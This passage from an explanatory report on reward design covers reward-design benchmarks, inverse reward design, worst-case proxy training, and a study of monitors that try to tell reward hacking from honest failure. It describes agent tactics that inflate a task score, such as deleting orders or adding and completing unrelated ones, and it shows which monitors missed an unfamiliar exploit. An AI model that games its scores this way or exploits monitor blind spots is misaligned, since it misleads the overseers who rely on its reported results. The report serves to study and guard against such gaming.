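| 12 tabletop tasks | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
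| 4 humanoid tasks | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Both systems used GPT-5 and the same amount of training. On two tasks, Lee and colleagues added one feature at a time to Eureka. Analysing the pictures helped by far the most, raising the instruction rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

The instruction rating is the weak point because another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, assigned it from videos. In the basketball task, the robot has to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. Reward Design Agent's robots never succeeded because, according to Lee and colleagues, the reward for catching discouraged them from trying to throw. GPT-4.1 still gave them a perfect average rating of 1.00. Without this task, Reward Design Agent's lead over Eureka on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

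A model that watches videos can also miss what video doesn't show, such as how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm. The method takes 240 to 360 hours on a high-end graphics processor for one humanoid task, so 10,000 such tasks would take at least 2.4 million hours. The prompts also include each benchmark's own success condition, which people wrote.

### Testing a reward at the right level of skill

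With a trusted measure of success, a designer can compare rewards by training an agent on each for a short time. *RHYVE*, by Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), shows that which reward does best can depend on when the test takes place. Suppose a robot has never touched a drawer handle. It can't yet learn anything from a reward for opening the drawer, so a reward for approaching the handle will do better in an early test. Once the robot can grasp the handle, the reward for approaching it may only hinder further learning.

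RHyVE therefore treats each reward as a hypothesis about what will help the agent at its present level. At several points in training, it makes identical copies of the agent, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and scores every copy with the same measure of success. It repeats the comparison to see whether the same reward keeps winning. If one reward wins throughout, RHyVE uses it for all of training. If an early winner later loses to another reward, RHyVE switches between them. If the results are unstable, it does not force a switch.

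The main test used a robot arm opening a cabinet, with three rewards written by people. Each figure is an average over eight runs.

| Training | Peak success score | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward from the start, with extra training equal to the cost of RHyVE's tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up on the easier reward, then the task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
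| Warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training explains most of the gain in peak score but none of the gain in final success. The warm-up helped the robot retain what it had learned, although the robot still failed most of the time.

Wu and colleagues also tried two sets of rewards written by language models. The same warm-up raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in the other. For the second set, they chose a schedule using some random seeds and tested it on others, but the paper gives both 0.298 and 0.125 as the result, so it is unclear how well this worked.

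These comparisons depend entirely on the shared measure of success. If it counts a spout near a bucket as pouring, as one of Eureka's fitness scores did, RHyVE will select whichever reward moves the spout there fastest. A reward can also pass a short test if its loophole takes longer to find. When Wu and colleagues tried a cube-stacking task, every method failed, so the task showed no difference between them.

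### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach accepts that the reward is probably incomplete. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in those situations:

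$$P(\tilde r \mid r^{*}) \propto e^{\beta V(\tilde r,\, r^{*})}$$

Here r̃ is the written reward and r* is the true one. V is the average true reward earned by an agent that follows r̃ in the world the designer had in mind, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

Suppose a designer who has seen only dirt and grass writes a reward for a robot. The robot earns 10 for reaching a depot, and loses 1 for each square of dirt it crosses and 3 for each square of grass. It then arrives somewhere with lava, which counts as 0 because the reward doesn't mention it. A short route crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, and a long one crosses eight squares of dirt. Taken literally, the reward gives 8 for the short route and 2 for the long one, so the robot drives into the lava.

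The designer would have written the same reward whether she hated lava, liked it or didn't care, because none of these would have affected behaviour in a world without lava. Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely values for a square of lava. The written reward gives it no reason to prefer one of them:

| True value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −32 | 2 |
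| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| +20 | 48 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 2 |
| Worst case | −32 | 2 |

A robot that accounts for its uncertainty but maximises the average still takes the short route, so it also has to be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the long one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other forms of caution, such as comparing each state with a familiar reference.

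In tests on small maps, the cautious robot avoided lava far more often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw readings, and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

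The robot would avoid unfamiliar squares even when they are valuable. If they were gold worth 20 each, it would still take the long way round and give up 46 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

They compare their method to the way people interpret language. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. A goal description such as "tidy up the kitchen" can be interpreted the same way. A person who says this while looking at a pile of dirty plates has given no opinion about the letters on the table, so a robot shouldn't take the omission as permission to throw them away. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the possible true rewards can differ in kind from those a designer can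 write, which helps when the designer writes only a short sentence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test the method on sentences, and applying it to them would be difficult. The agent needs a set of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one, and it must work out how each one would affect behaviour. This is manageable for four kinds of terrain but not for everything in a kitchen. The method also treats the designer's errors as random, whereas a language model may make the same mistake in thousands of rewards.

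A more basic problem is that inverse reward design assumes the reward works well in the world it was written for, so it protects against omissions that matter in new situations but not against a reward that was wrong from the start. Many of the faults described earlier violate this assumption. OMNI-EPIC's arena reward, for example, measured the robot's distance from the target zone instead of the cube's. Inverse reward design would treat the resulting behaviour, driving into the zone without the cube, as evidence of what the designer wanted.

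### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues are also cautious, but they replace the designer's situation with a base policy whose behaviour is already known, such as typical human driving. They consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it.

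Liu and colleagues solved the adversary's problem exactly, so training needs no search through possible rewards. It maximises the guaranteed gain in true reward described in the previous section, which depends on the correlation, the gain in proxy reward and χ², a measure of how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, and one policy gains 2 on the proxy with a χ² of 20, while another gains 1 with a χ² of 1.5. Ordinary training would select the first policy for its larger proxy gain, but the cautious method would select the second, because its guaranteed gain is 0.59, compared with 0.06 for the first.

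Liu and colleagues tested this on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering game and a language model trained on a learned reward. Their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*, and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is less surprising, since the method maximises worst-case reward.

In one variant, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. A designer can see from the adversary's weights which features an agent could most easily exploit. This variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features that were missing during training.

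The main difficulty is choosing the correlation between the written reward and the true one. Nobody can measure it, because nobody has written down the true reward, and the guarantee fails if the assumed value is wrong. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

The guarantee also does not cover situations that the base policy never enters. To discourage the agent from entering them, the method trains a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. When this network was trained too little, agents still entered these situations.

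### Telling gaming from honest failure

A monitor can look for cheating by reading a record of the agent's actions. It has to distinguish cheating from ordinary mistakes, since both can produce a higher score than the work deserves. The grid-world test for high reward with low success had a similar problem because it flagged agents that were still learning.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task that distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary failure. An agent has to check four orders against delivery records. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that are marked complete, but it can remove orders from the list or mark them complete without checking them. Kezendirane labeled each run by replaying it, undoing any such manipulation and recalculating the score. A drop in the score meant that the manipulation had inflated it.

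A small Llama model did the task 60 times. It tried to manipulate the score in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. Different monitors then read the same records:

| Monitor | Manipulations caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, main prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stricter definition of manipulation | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, main prompt | 9 | 1 |
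| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

With the main prompt, a randomly chosen manipulation received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure with an inflated score 64% of the time for Llama and 80% for Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini's figure is uncertain because it is based on only 14 manipulations (the 95% interval runs from 66% to 93%).

False alarms matter because honest failure is usually much more common than cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 runs and fails honestly in 500. At the rates in the table, Llama with the second prompt would flag about 19 of the cheats and 286 of the honest failures. Gemini would flag about 13 cheats and 14 honest failures, few enough runs for a person to review in an afternoon.

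The fixed rules did best because they describe the two manipulations Kezendirane already knew about. He also tested a third that no rule or prompt mentioned. An agent that has finished two of its four orders scores 50%. If it adds two unrelated orders to the list and completes them, its score rises to 67% with no further progress on the task. Neither the rules nor Gemini caught any of the 25 such runs, although most of Gemini's explanations mentioned the extra orders.

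Llama flagged all 25 when it used the stricter definition and the plain record of actions, and it flagged none of 25 honest failures. But every explanation included the false claim that the agent had removed orders. With more detailed evidence, Llama also flagged 15 of the honest failures. An alarm can be useful even if its explanation is wrong, but a reviewer who checks the explanation may dismiss the alarm.

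A system that invents thousands of goals will keep producing loopholes that nobody has named, so the 25 unfamiliar runs are a better guide to how a monitor would perform on such a system than the 14 familiar ones. Kezendirane suggests having the monitor recalculate the score without the suspicious action, but he did not test this.

### What inspecting 100 goals can catch

People bring in the most outside information, but they are slow. At five minutes per goal, the rate given earlier, checking a random sample of 100 goals takes just over eight hours, while checking all 10,000 takes about 830 hours.

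Suppose 1% of the goals have a faulty reward or success check. The chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If about 100 of 10,000 goals are faulty and a reviewer checks a random sample of 100, the reviewer will find nothing wrong more than a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty goal, the reviewer would need to check 299 goals, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes each. Even if a sample of 100 contains no faulty goals, the fault rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 300 faulty goals in the full set.

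These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. Some of Eureka's errors could be seen only by comparing the reward with the simulator line by line. If a reviewer notices 70% of faults, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 drops to about 50%.

Finding a fault in one goal out of 100 does not fix any faults in the other 99. It helps most when the faults share a cause, such as a function that a model copied from one program to the next, because the reviewer can then search for that function elsewhere. If the faults are unrelated, the reviewer can use the sample to estimate how many there are, but not to locate the rest.

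Reviewers are more likely to find faulty checks if they sample from the goals that the agent practises most. In the previous section's example, a curriculum kept 500 goals out of 10,000, and 100 of those 500 had checks that always passed. A random sample of ten from the 500 has an 89% chance of including at least one of those 100, compared with about 10% for a sample of ten from the full 10,000.

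A monitor can direct reviewers to suspicious runs, but they should still inspect some that it did not flag, since Gemini flagged none of the 25 runs with an unfamiliar exploit. Random inspection is likely to miss rare faults that do great harm, though. If one of 10,000 goals would teach a robot something dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it.
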